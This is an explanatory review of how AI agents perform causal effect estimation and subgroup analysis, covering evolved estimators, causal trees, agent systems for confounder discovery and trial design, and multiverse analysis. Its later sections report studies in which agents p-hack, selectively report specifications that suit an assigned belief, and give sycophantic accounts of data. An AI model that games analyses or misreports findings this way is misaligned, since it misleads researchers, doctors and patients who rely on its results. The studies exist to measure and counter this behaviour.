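The most favourable results come from a task where the design is fixed and only the estimator has to be chosen. *InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) uses language models to improve an estimator through a process that resembles evolution. The system starts with a simple program. A model, either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Flash with some help from Claude Sonnet 4, rewrites the program, and the system scores the new version on simulated datasets whose true effects are known. It keeps an archive of good and varied programs, shows some of them to the model with their scores, and asks for another rewrite. After 100 rounds, it tests the best program once on datasets not used in the search.

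Wang and colleagues compared the results with 58 human entries in a 2022 competition on evaluating health policies. The average error here is the root mean squared error, and the 90% intervals should contain the true effect 90% of the time.

| Estimator | Average error | Intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, single attempt | 33.1 | 40% |
| Human entries (median) | 23.2 | 57% |
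| Evolved programs (median of 12) | 18.8 | 84% |

The evolved program with the smallest error, 14.4, beat 51 of the 58 human entries on that measure. No human entry beat either of the two best evolved programs on both error and interval coverage. *Towards Automated Causal Effect Estimation with Self-Evolving AI*, the ICML version of the paper, therefore places the best estimator on the Pareto frontier of the human entries. This is a strong result, although seven human entries had a smaller error. The evolved programs also did far better than GPT-5's single attempt, so much of the gain came from repeated feedback.

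The comparison favors the evolved programs in one way, because the search could use the true effects in 30 datasets from the same competition, while the human entrants presumably had to submit their methods without such feedback. When the true effects are unknown, as they would be for a hospital, Wang and colleagues replace them with a score that they calculate from the observed data, for most tasks using the doubly robust formula described earlier. On the competition data, the best program evolved this way still had an average error of 16.9. On another benchmark, every program evolved this way did worse than a causal forest, a standard method.

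Like any doubly robust estimate, this substitute score can't detect a missing confounder. If severity were missing from the hospital's records, 100 rounds of evolution would steadily move the estimator closer to a wrong answer.

### Why estimation is easier to automate than identification

Once an agent has fixed the estimand and the design, it can simulate data with a known effect and test whether its estimation code recovers that effect. *Automated Synthesis and Adversarial Validation of Executable Causal Research Pipelines* (2026) describes an agent that does this. One part of the system writes the analysis code from a study protocol, while another generates synthetic data from the same protocol. The code has to recover the known effect in the synthetic data before the system applies it to the real data. This should catch a program that reports the first-stage coefficient or drops most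 of the sample, but it can't catch a mistake in the protocol, because the synthetic data would contain the same mistake.

Identification depends on how people came to get the treatment, which the dataset may not record. The reminder example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the reminder also led doctors to watch their patients more closely, and this alone lowered mortality by half a percentage point. If the instrument has a direct effect κ on the outcome and changes treatment for a share π of patients, the estimate is

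τ + κ/π

where τ is the drug's true effect on those patients. With κ = −0.5 and π = 0.2, the estimate of −5 points is made up of a true effect of −2.5 and a bias of −2.5. The instrument is strong, the code is correct and simulated data that assume κ = 0 would confirm it. To find the error, someone would have to ask the doctors what they did when they got the reminder.

The same formula shows why a small error of judgment can cause a large error in the estimate. If the reminder had changed treatment for only 5% of patients, the same half-point effect would have added 10 points of bias. An agent may find several possible instruments in a large dataset, but it can't fully determine from the data alone which of them satisfy the exclusion restriction. Standard statistical code is also common in models' training data, while the reason a particular instrument is valid may appear in only one paper,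 or be known only to the people who ran the programme.

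## Finding subgroups in which the effect differs

An average effect can hide large differences between patients. In the first hospital's records, the pneumonia drug lowered mortality by 10 percentage points in severe cases and by 5 in mild ones. Severity is therefore an effect modifier, a characteristic that the size of the treatment effect depends on. Finding effect modifiers helps doctors decide whom to treat, and it can reveal that a treatment with no effect on average helps some patients.

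A variable can predict the outcome strongly without being an effect modifier. *Causal Stability Selection* (2026) separates the two roles with a linear model, which in the notation used so far is

Y = Xβ + T × Xγ + noise

Covariates with nonzero coefficients in β predict the outcome whether or not the patient is treated, while those with nonzero coefficients in γ change the treatment effect. In the larger hospital, severe patients were far more likely to die, but the drug saved 5 in 100 patients in both severity groups, so severity's coefficient in γ was zero.

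Which subgroup benefits more can also depend on the scale. In the first hospital, the drug cut mortality from 40% to 30% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones. Mortality fell by more percentage points in severe cases, but the drug prevented half the deaths in mild cases and only a quarter in severe ones. An agent that looks at both scales and reports the more striking one has chosen the scale based on the results.

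### How a causal tree splits a sample

A causal tree searches for effect modifiers automatically. Suppose 1,000 patients take part in a randomised trial of the drug. The algorithm tries every covariate and every cut-off, estimates the treatment effect on each side of the split, and in the simplest version picks the split with the highest value of

(n₁ × n₂ / n) × (τ̂₁ − τ̂₂)²

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients on the two sides of the split, n is their sum, and τ̂₁ and τ̂₂ are the estimated effects. If the estimates are −10 points for 500 severe patients and −5 for 500 mild ones, the split on severity has a score of 250 × 25 = 6,250. A split at age 70 that gives two equal groups with estimated effects of −8 and −7 has a score of only 250 × 1 = 250. The tree therefore splits on severity and then repeats the search within each group. The final groups are called leaves, and each has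 a readable rule, such as "severe and under 60", and its own effect estimate.

The tree chooses splits where the difference looks large, and some differences look large only by chance. Suppose the drug does nothing, and 2,000 trial patients each have a 20% risk of dying. An analyst divides them into 20 separate groups of 100 and tests the drug in each at the 5% level. The probability of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Each group's estimate has a standard error of 8 percentage points, and the largest of 20 such estimates is on average about 1.9 standard errors above zero. The best-looking group will therefore typically show a benefit of about 15 points, which is three quarters of the 20% risk of dying.

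A stricter threshold reduces false findings but misses more real ones. With 20 tests, the Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0025 in each, which brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5%. But if the drug really lowered mortality by 16 points in one group, the chance of detecting that effect would fall from 52% to 15%.

*Recursive Partitioning for Heterogeneous Causal Effects* (Athey and Imbens, 2015) proposes honest estimation, which uses one part of the sample to choose the splits and a separate part to estimate the effect in each leaf. If the drug does nothing, the group that looked best in the first part has an average estimated effect of zero in the second, and a test there gives a false finding 5% of the time. The estimates are less precise, because using only half the patients makes the standard error about 1.4 times as large. In the paper's simulations,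 the 95% intervals from honest trees contained the true effect as often as they should.

Honest estimation protects the estimate for a chosen group, but it doesn't ensure that the tree chose the right group. *Accuracy Limits of Causal Trees for Individualized Treatment Effects* (2025) proves that even honest trees can have worst-case errors that shrink more slowly than any power of the sample size. This happens because the tree takes the best-looking split at each step and never revisits it.

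Analysts can also go wrong when they compare two leaves by whether each effect is statistically significant. The right check is an interaction test, which tests the difference between the effects. Suppose the estimated effect is −8 points in one leaf and −4 in the other, each with a standard error of 3. Only the first is statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the drug works only in the first leaf. The difference of 4 points has a standard error of 4.2, so it is well within chance. With two leaves of equal size, a trial needs about four times as many patients to detect a difference between their effects as to detect an overall effect of the same size.

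### How Lee and colleagues add a language model to the tree

Po-Han Lee and colleagues, in *LLM-based Agents for Automated Confounder Discovery and Subgroup Analysis in Causal Inference*, use an agent to interpret a causal tree and find confounders. The procedure runs in a loop:

1. A causal tree divides the patients into leaves and estimates an effect for each.
2. The agent turns each leaf into a rule in words and suggests why its effect might arise.
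3. It breaks the rule into smaller questions, such as how a certain disease affects the outcome.
4. For each question, it retrieves ten passages from a database of cardiology textbooks and keeps the best three. If they don't help, it searches outside sources such as PubMed.
5. It proposes candidate confounders from the rules and passages, and combines the proposals into one list.
6. A medical expert approves or rejects the list. After a rejection, the agent starts again.
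7. The program draws many bootstrap samples, which are random resamples of the data, and fits a causal tree to each. The spread of a patient's estimates across these trees gives a 95% interval for that patient.
8. Patients whose intervals are wider than average count as unstable. The loop repeats on them until the agent finds no new confounders.

Each patient's final estimate comes from the latest round that has a suitable leaf for that patient.

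Lee and colleagues tested this on patients with acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks, from a Taiwanese insurance database covering a million people from 2000 to 2008. They studied two treatments labelled BET and ACE, presumably beta blockers and ACE inhibitors. For privacy, the models had to run on a local server, so the team used four open medical models: Med42-v2, Palmyra-Med, Meditron and OpenBioLLM. All four are much less capable than today's general models.

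For BET, all four models eventually named the same five confounders: hypertension, heart failure, atrial fibrillation, coronary artery disease and diabetes. For ACE, only hypertension and diabetes appeared on all four lists. A cardiologist could probably have named most of these confounders without a causal tree.

The main result is the average width of the 95% intervals on test patients.

| Method | Width for BET | Width for ACE |
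|---|---|---|
| Tree before the agent's first round | 0.260 | 0.246 |
| Med42, round 1 | 0.148 | 0.167 |
| Med42, round 2 | 0.139 | 0.148 |
| Med42, round 3 | 0.133 | 0.141 |
| Generalized random forest (no agent) | 0.182 | 0.200 |
| Causal forest (no agent) | 0.211 | 0.250 |

The two forests are standard methods that average many trees. With Palmyra-Med, the BET intervals also narrowed to 0.133, and the ACE intervals narrowed to 0.132 after two rounds. Lee and colleagues suggest that unobserved confounders may explain why 169 patients for BET and 446 for ACE were unstable in every round.

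Looking for confounders among the variables a tree splits on is questionable, because the splits show where the estimated effect differs, not what causes both treatment and outcome. In the larger hospital, comparing treated and untreated patients gives −5 points among both severe and mild cases, so a tree that doesn't adjust for confounding won't split on severity. It leaves the patients together, with a misleading estimate of +13, and the rules the agent reads don't mention severity, the one variable it needed to find.

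### What the width of an interval can show

Lee and colleagues use interval width as their main measure of whether the estimates are unbiased. But a narrow interval can surround a wrong estimate, as it did when the agent left out severity in the larger hospital. Resampling doesn't help, because every resample contains the same bias. In the extreme case, a program that returned an effect of zero for every patient would have intervals of zero width. The comparison with the forests has the same weakness, since it can't show whether the forests' intervals were too wide or the agent's were too narrow.

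Wide intervals aren't a sign of hidden confounding. In a randomised trial with 20% mortality, the interval is about ±16 points for a leaf of 100 patients and about ±4 for a leaf of 1,600, although neither leaf has any confounding. Intervals also widen when few patients in a leaf got the treatment, or when a patient is close to a cut-off and lands in different leaves in different resamples. An unrecorded confounder such as frailty might affect every leaf without making any of them look unusual.

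The rule for choosing unstable patients would select some even in perfect data, because some intervals are always wider than average unless all have the same width. Each round also keeps only some of the patients left from the previous one, so the number of unstable patients has to fall. The 169 and 446 patients may well have something in common that a doctor should look at, but finding them is not evidence of unobserved confounders.

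Repeatedly selecting on width can also make the intervals less trustworthy. If an analyst has four valid 95% intervals for the same effect, each from 20 different patients with normally distributed outcomes, the narrowest contains the true effect only about 90% of the time. This is because a small sample often has a narrow interval when its patients happen to vary less than usual. The problem is worse when outcomes are rare. If a drug halves a 10% risk of death, a leaf with 10 treated and 10 untreated patients has a 21% chance of containing no deaths. Every bootstrap sample from that leaf then shows an effect of exactly zero, so the interval has no width and misses the true effect of −5 percentage points. The rule would count these patients as stable and drop them from further checks.

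Narrower intervals are an improvement if their coverage, the share that contain the true effect, remains adequate. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents search for covariates that predict the outcome in randomised experiments, where better predictions make the estimate more precise without biasing it. The data arrive in batches, and the agent must fix its analysis of each batch before it sees that batch's outcomes, which it can then use to improve its analysis of the next batch. Across ten tasks and twelve language models, the intervals were 13% to 17% narrower on average than without covariate adjustment, and every model passed the coverage check on every task.

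The same rule could apply to subgroups. An agent would name a subgroup, test it on the next batch and use the result only to choose what to test after that. Unlike honest estimation with a fixed split, this wouldn't require setting aside half the data for the search, but if the agent named a subgroup late, few patients would be left to test it on.

Lee and colleagues also say that their method reduces experts' workload, but they don't report how long the experts spent, how often they rejected a list or how long the same work takes without the agent. An expert still has to review every round. Their study shows that the loop runs and that the intervals get narrower, but it doesn't establish whether the effect estimates improved.

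### Tests with a known answer

A simulation could settle much of this. Researchers could keep the real covariates from the Taiwanese records and generate treatments and outcomes with known effects. Some versions would give everyone the same effect, and others would hide a confounder from the agent. Researchers could then count how often the intervals contain the true effect and how often the agent reports a subgroup that doesn't exist. They could also test the paper's claim directly by checking whether the unstable patients are the ones whose estimates the hidden confounder distorts.

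Results from real trials provide a second test. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* describes a two-step workflow. Researchers first check whether an observational analysis reproduces a good trial's result, then apply the same protocol to groups that the trial under-represented, such as older patients. Agreement on the overall effect makes the data and design more believable, but it doesn't confirm the subgroup results, because errors in different subgroups can cancel out in the average.

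Current agents do well on simpler tests of this kind. *TrialAgentBench* (Clifton, 2026) had 24 models analyse simulated clinical trials with known effects, then reran each agent's code on new trials. The strongest agents' 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% to 95% of the time, even though the trial records were messy. However, most of the difficulty in a subgroup search lies in deciding what to estimate.

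*Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests that harder task. An agent receives a table with 53 to 65 variables and at least a million rows, and has to work out what affects a named outcome. The 15 simulated datasets contain 351 planted effects, some of which apply only to a subpopulation. The paper checks a claim by intervening on the variable in the simulation and seeing whether the outcome changes as the agent said it would. All the language-model systems used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken.

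| System | Claims that were correct | Planted effects found |
|---|---|---|
| Standard subgroup analysis | 6% | 5% |
| Language model without code | 18% | 33% |
| Claude Code | 31% | 39% |
| HypAgent (the researchers' own) | 47% | 51% |

More than half of even the best system's claims were wrong, though the scoring was strict and counted a claimed effect of 7 points as wrong if the true effect was 6. With a million rows, chance can hardly explain these errors, so correcting for multiple tests wouldn't have helped much. In 69% of its misses, HypAgent found a relevant variable but got the form or size of the effect wrong. Effects specific to a subpopulation were among the hardest for all the systems, because the agent has to find the boundary of the group as well as the variable.

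HypAgent's advantage came mostly from checking its ideas against the data. It tests whether a third variable changes the effect and whether the effect remains after adjusting for possible confounders. Without this step, the share of correct claims fell from 47% to 16%. The language model's unaided guesses may be correct more often here than in real research, because another Claude model proposed the planted effects.

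### TrialGenie and its successors

TrialGenie (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025, preprint) searches for subgroups in hospital records to help design clinical trials. Its five agents act as a supervisor, a trial specialist, a data specialist, a clinician and a statistician. If the statistician agent finds no significant overall effect, it can ask the clinician agent for a covariate and a cut-off, then estimate the effect on each side of the cut-off. The search stops if several splits show no significant effect.

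Searching for subgroups because the overall result was disappointing is a well-known source of false findings. He, Wu and colleagues give the example of an analyst who finds no effect in a migraine trial, then splits the data by age and sex until one subgroup shows a significant effect. TrialGenie followed almost the same procedure in a case study on dialysis and similar treatments for kidney injury. Its clinician agent asked for splits by sex, age, lactate and sodium, which gave eight subgroups. If the treatment did nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 34%, though overlap between the groups changes this somewhat. None of the eight showed a significant effect, and TrialGenie rightly reported no effect.

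TrialGenie can also try different combinations of eligibility criteria and calculate how much each criterion changes the estimated effect. This is in effect a subgroup search. Ten optional criteria define 1,024 possible patient groups, and choosing among them by their results creates the same problem as choosing a leaf the same way.

The developers tested the subgroup search on simulated data for 1,000 patients. The treatment had no overall effect but was harmful below a certain score on SOFA, a scale of organ failure, and helpful above it. With all four language models, TrialGenie split the patients by SOFA score, at 7 or 8. With the cut-off at 8, the estimated hazard ratios, which compare death rates with and without treatment, were 1.38 below it and 0.73 above it.

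TrialGenie got the direction of the difference right but apparently not its size. The simulation added 1 to the logarithm of the treated patients' hazard below the cut-off and subtracted 1 above it, so the two hazard ratios should differ by a factor of e², or about 7.4, but the estimates differ by a factor of 1.9. With the cut-off at 7, the interval for the group that benefits ran from 0.69 to 1.00, just short of significance. The simulated data contained only two covariates, SOFA and age, so TrialGenie had little else to choose from. Since the data contained a real difference, this test can't show how often TrialGenie reports one that doesn't exist.

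In a separate test of overall effects, TrialGenie's 95% interval contained the true hazard ratio in three of four simulated datasets. In the fourth, the true ratio was 0.5 and TrialGenie's estimate was 0.63. All four language models gave identical estimates because they chose the same matching method. Their agreement is therefore evidence about the statistical tool, but little evidence about the models' judgment.

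In July 2026, several of the same researchers published a system called EmulatRx, which has the same five agent roles and also covers Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease. According to Weill Cornell Medicine's *AI Research Team Could Streamline Clinical Trial Design*, it reproduced many treatment effects from past trials and flagged cases where a treatment helped one group but posed risks to another. Researchers can pause it and correct its decisions, but it still needs broader validation before clinical use. A student project at Purdue University is at an earlier stage. Its poster (Purdue Data Mine, 2026) describes agents that propose subgroups, with people approving the result at two points, and lists comparison with trial results as future work.

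These systems help to design trials, so the trial that tests a false subgroup should eventually expose it. That makes them safer than an agent whose findings go straight to doctors, but finding an error through a failed trial is expensive. A panellist at the *14th Annual University of Pennsylvania Conference on statistical issues in clinical trials* described several cases in which a subgroup from an exploratory trial led to later trials that failed, and called this potentially "a huge research waste".

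### What makes a subgroup claim credible

Medical researchers have agreed criteria for judging such claims. A widely used set is ICEMAN, short for the Instrument for Assessing the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses. *Characteristics and interpretation of subgroup analyses based on tumour characteristics*, the plan for a survey of cancer trials, applies its version for randomised trials, which has five core questions:

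1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference in advance?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does an interaction test suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did they test only a few effect modifiers, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the modifier is a continuous measurement, did they avoid arbitrary cut-offs?

An older set of ten criteria by Sun and colleagues addresses similar issues. *Systematic evaluation of subgroup analyses of inhaled treprostinil in pulmonary hypertension* explains that four of the criteria are questions about the study's design, two about the analysis and four about the wider context. The set gives no overall score, so evaluators have to weigh the answers themselves.

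Human researchers often fall short of these standards. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials* examined 379 cancer trials with more than 330,000 participants and rated the credibility of most of their claims of subgroup differences as low or very low under ICEMAN. Regulators have still approved drugs based on such results, sometimes when those results conflicted with the trial's overall finding.

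TrialGenie's procedure does poorly on these questions. Its clinician agent gives some medical reasoning for each split it proposes, but only after the overall result is known, and it doesn't have to predict which group will benefit. The statistician agent then compares the hazard ratios and intervals of the two groups, which is weaker evidence than a formal interaction test. It also relies on a stopping rule instead of correcting for the number of splits.

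### Reasons given before and after the result

An agent can help most before anyone has looked at the outcomes. It can read the trial reports and laboratory studies on a drug, list a few patient characteristics that might change its effect, and say for each one which patients should benefit more and why. The team can then date and store the list. Doing so would satisfy ICEMAN's first question if the predictions turn out right, and would help with the second and fourth. A person could do this too, but many teams probably don't because it takes days of reading.

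A good list of subgroups to test could make a significant result more likely to be right. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the subgroups an analyst might test have a real difference, and that a test detects half of the real differences and gives a false finding for 5% of the other subgroups. A significant result would then be right 53% of the time. If the agent used its reading to produce a list on which 30% of the differences were real, that figure would rise to 81%. Nobody seems to have measured how good such lists are in practice.

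A reason that the agent gives after seeing the result is much weaker evidence, because language models can explain almost anything. If an agent wrote a convincing rationale for 90% of real differences and 80% of false ones, asking for a rationale would raise the 53% only to 56%. In the system by Lee and colleagues, the agent sees each leaf's estimated effect before it explains the effect and searches the textbooks. A large medical literature will contain some support for most explanations, and real references make a chance finding more persuasive but no more likely to be true.

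A team can test an explanation by asking a fresh copy of the agent to explain the opposite result. Suppose the pneumonia drug seems to work better in patients over 70. The agent could write that older immune systems clear bacteria slowly and need more help. A fresh copy that is told the drug works better in younger patients could write that the drug only weakens the bacteria and a strong immune system has to kill them. If the two explanations sound equally plausible, neither should count as evidence.

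Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, argue for a similar reversal of roles, in which agents that analyse observational data look mainly for ways a claim could fail. For a subgroup, the agent could check whether the difference persists with a slightly different cut-off, appears in another hospital's records, or also appears for an outcome that the drug can't affect. The last check is especially useful with hospital records, because a difference in that outcome would point to confounding that varies between the groups.

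Readable rules help reviewers, since a doctor can judge "severe and under 60" more easily than the output of a forest, but producing them doesn't require a language model. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) describes an ordinary algorithm that turns effect estimates into rules of the form "(A and B) or C". The user chooses from a range of rules, from those that define large groups with modest effects to those that define small groups with large effects. Valid intervals for the effects in those groups still require separate data, as they do for a causal tree.

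## Running many analyses and reporting one

In a subgroup search, an agent varies which patients it compares. It can also vary the outcome, covariates, method and nearly everything else about an analysis, then report the combination with the most convenient result.

### How a few choices become hundreds of analyses

Suppose the hospital asks an agent whether the pneumonia drug lowers mortality. The agent could count deaths in hospital, within 30 days or within 90 days. It could date treatment from the doctor's order or from the first dose, and it could include or exclude patients who died on the first day. If there are also three sensible covariate lists, three ways of adjusting for them and two ways of handling missing values, the agent can choose from 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 216 specifications, and a competent analyst could defend most of them.

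Human analysts disagree for the same reason. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

Reporting one of many analyses can distort results even when the analyst doesn't intend to mislead. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gives the example of an agent with two analyses to choose from. It reports analysis A with probability 1 − p, where p is A's p-value, and otherwise reports analysis B. If there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so A should be significant at the 5% level 5% of the time. But among the runs that report A, it is significant 2 × 0.05 − 0.05² = 9.75% of the time, so a mild preference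 for better-looking results almost doubles the rate of false findings.

Agents have also made it cheap to run many analyses. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), an agent fitted 100 specifications and chose one to report in about 15 minutes, for about $1.68. Someone could get 20 such reports for about $34 and publish only one.

### Significant results from data with no effect

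He et al. measured how often a narrow search produces false positives. They removed the treatment effect from randomised experiments and let eleven language models revise their covariate adjustment over ten rounds, showing them the estimate and p-value each time. The models could not change the treatment or the outcome, but they still reported a significant effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, when 5% would be expected by chance.

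The rate is far higher when the agent can also choose what to study. Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated data in which every effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 54% of cases and GPT-6.1-Sol in 88%, so stronger models still have this problem. Some agents corrected their p-values for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't fix the problem because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on what they had seen in the data.

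### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues tested whether a stated belief affects what an agent reports on four disputed questions: whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, whether coffee is good for health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two short descriptions of a researcher, one for each side of the debate, and gave each description to 20 agents. All the agents had the same data and the same instruction to analyse them rigorously. The descriptions didn't ask for any particular result.

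Each agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in ten rounds, each time fitting ten specifications, looking at the results and deciding what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 specifications as its main finding. Miao and colleagues kept the 137 of 160 reports that another AI judged free of major errors. Human statisticians also passed most of a sample of reports.

Agents with opposing beliefs reported different effects on all four questions. For immigration, human researchers had already analysed the same survey data, and 42 of their teams had a known position on immigration policy. Average estimates from teams with opposing positions differed by 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each one-point rise in the immigrant share of the population. The two groups of agents differed by 0.020, or 72% of the human gap. The agents differed much more than the human teams in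 statistical significance, with a gap of 5.7 between their average z-statistics (the estimate divided by its standard error), compared with 0.6 for the human teams.

Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real link with welfare attitudes. The two groups still differed by 0.008. They also kept disagreeing when told exactly which quantity to estimate, and when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude.

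### Exploration and selection

A belief can influence which specifications an agent tries (exploration) and which it reports (selection). Miao and colleagues logged every specification, so they could separate the two. They counted the gap's growth from the first round to the tenth as exploration, and any further difference between the tenth-round average and the reported results as selection.

Suppose two groups of agents with opposing views study the pneumonia drug. In the first round, both groups' estimates average −4.5 points. By the tenth round, their estimates average −6 and −3, and the results they report average −8 and −1. Exploration has added 3 points to the gap between the groups, and selection has added another 4.

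In the experiment, the gap was close to zero in the first round on all four questions, and both exploration and selection then widened it substantially. For immigration, specifications that used the number of foreign-born residents (the stock) mostly gave negative effects, while those that used the number arriving (the flow) mostly gave positive ones. The odds of using flows were about twice as high for the pro-immigration agents as for the anti-immigration agents.

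The logs also show that the bias arose without open cheating, because agents looked for problems only when a result was unwelcome. Two agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same negative estimate from a simple regression. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding. The pro-immigration agent suspected confounding between countries and decided to compare each country only with itself over time. That correction is respectable, and on average it made a positive result slightly less likely.

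### The same question with a different result

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the same immigration question and got a different answer. They ran Claude Code (Opus 4.7) and Codex (GPT-5.5) 20 times each under three sets of instructions. One set was neutral, another described the agent as a social scientist who believes that immigration reduces support for social policies, and the third told the agent to favour results that fit the hypothesis.

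The stated belief changed the agents' methods. Claude Code included more countries, for example, and Codex used more elaborate models. But the average estimate of both agents moved only from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations. Claude Code concluded in favour of the hypothesis in five of 20 runs, up from two, and Codex in four, up from three. Both increases could be due to chance.

When Claude Code was instructed to favour the hypothesis, the share of its verdicts supporting it rose from 10% to 90%, but the share of its estimates that were negative and significant rose only from 19% to 26%. The instruction had little effect on Codex's verdicts, which supported the hypothesis in five runs, up from three.

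Several differences in design could explain why a belief moved the estimates in one study and not in the other.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 |
| Comparison | Against immigration or for it | Against immigration or no stated belief |
| Reminders of the belief | Before every round | None after the start |
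| Order of work | Ten rounds, each informed by earlier results | A written plan before any analysis |
| Estimates compared | The one each agent chose to report | The average of all estimates in each run |

The order of work probably matters a lot. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, the belief also made almost no difference in the first round, before the agents had seen any results. Alizadeh and colleagues had their agents plan before seeing results, then told them to follow the plan as written and not to tune the results. Their agents therefore had much less opportunity for the gradual drift that produced the gap in Miao and colleagues' experiment.

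An average over every specification in a run can't reveal selection, because it stays the same whichever specification the agent puts forward. Claude Code did not have to pick a headline estimate, so any selection could show up only in its written verdict. If it had been forced to pick one, the instruction to favour the hypothesis might have changed the reported estimate too. "Estimates unchanged" therefore means that the whole set of estimates barely changed, and a reader who saw only the agent's preferred one might have been misled.

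Newer models may also be harder to influence, since Gunsilius and colleagues report that the latest generation appears robust to steering by assigned beliefs. Nobody seems to have changed these design features one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

### Pressure for a particular result

Bertran and colleagues also found that agents' conclusions depended more on whether they were told to search for support than on whether the hypothesis was described as plausible. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models). The agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets, with the estimand fixed in advance. Describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. The share of supportive conclusions differed by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, between the most sceptical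 instructions and those that most strongly encouraged a search for support.

The largest difference came from a randomised trial of AI coding tools, where the analyst could still choose how to transform the outcome, which outliers to drop and how to calculate the standard errors.

An AI auditor that read the full record of each run rejected more than half of the analyses by agents told to look for support, compared with 21% to 23% of the rest. These rejections narrowed the difference in conclusions but didn't eliminate it.

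An agent's refusal to search for significant results is weak protection, because it can depend on how the user describes the task. *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?* (Asher et al., 2026) tested two coding agents on data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026) reports that the agents treated direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct and kept their estimates stable. When the request made the same search sound like good practice, they searched systematically and reported inflated effects. The inflation was greater where the research design left more choices open.

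### When only the wording changes

An agent can also mislead readers by misdescribing its results, even if it runs no extra analyses. Balani and Panda separate factual sycophancy, where the model changes its claim about the data to suit the user, from tonal sycophancy, where the claim stays correct but the language becomes too positive or too negative. They gave a language model summaries of four invented studies under four kinds of instruction and collected 30 responses for each combination of study and instruction, which another model judged. The table gives the percentage of responses that made a wrong claim about the data.

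| What the data showed | Neutral | Honesty requested | Positive signs wanted | Harsh criticism wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0 | 0 | 3 | 97 |
| An apparent effect due to confounding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No effect, in a large study | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| No clear effect, in a study too small to tell | 3 | 13 | 100 | 70 |

When asked for harsh criticism, the model rejected a real effect, citing the sample size or the suspicious regularity of the results. This matters for teams that ask a second agent to criticize the first one's findings, because a critic that rejects every finding can't help them tell which ones are real.

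When asked for positive signs in the small study, the model tended to call the result a credible finding of no effect, although the study was too small to show that. It didn't usually invent an effect. Balani and Panda say these two combinations account for nearly all the factual errors, but another 21 of the 88 errors came from harsh criticism of the small study.

Tone changed much more often. Harsh instructions made the language more negative in 83% to 100% of responses, whatever the data showed. These figures are less reliable because the judge marked many responses as both factually wrong and changed only in tone, which should be impossible.

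The absence of errors on confounded data offers limited reassurance, because the summary already included the finding that the effect disappeared after an adjustment, and the model only had to repeat it. In an ordinary causal analysis, the agent would have to discover the confounder first.

### The m-value and Agentic Bootstrap

Miao and colleagues propose a number that shows whether a published result is unusual among the results that other defensible analyses would give. The m-value, short for multiverse value, keeps the data fixed and varies the analysis, whereas a p-value keeps the analysis fixed and imagines new data. For a reported result t₀, it is

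m = 2 × min{ P[T(A) ≤ t₀], P[T(A) ≥ t₀] }

A is an analysis drawn at random from a set of defensible ones, and T(A) is its result on the same data. Suppose agents produce 4,000 defensible specifications for the pneumonia drug, and 50 of them show a benefit at least as large as the published one. The m-value is then 2 × 50/4,000 = 0.025, so the published result is far in the tail of the distribution of results.

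Agentic Bootstrap is their method for estimating the m-value:

1. A language model writes descriptions of researchers with opposing beliefs and of one with no stated belief.
2. Twenty agents per description each fit 100 specifications and log them all.
3. A reviewing agent removes specifications with major errors.
4. The program counts how many of the remaining results are at least as extreme as the reported one.

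For the immigration question, this left 4,392 specifications and cost about $100. The middle 95% of z-statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so defensible analyses of the same data could show a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95% of effect sizes spanned a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single analysis, so confidence intervals leave out most of the uncertainty on this question.

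Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 specifications reported by the human teams. If people had picked defensible analyses at random, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. The share was 40% among statistically significant human results and 17% among the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of substantial selective reporting. Selective reporting may not explain all of the excess, because about a fifth of the human analyses used types of model that the agents never tried.

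The m-value depends heavily on which analyses the agents sample. Gunsilius and colleagues point out that adding agents with extreme views on one side would make extreme results on that side look normal, even though the data and the published analysis stayed the same. Switching to GPT-5.4 made little difference, and the two versions agreed on 93% of the human results below 0.05. But this agreement could also come from tendencies the two models share.

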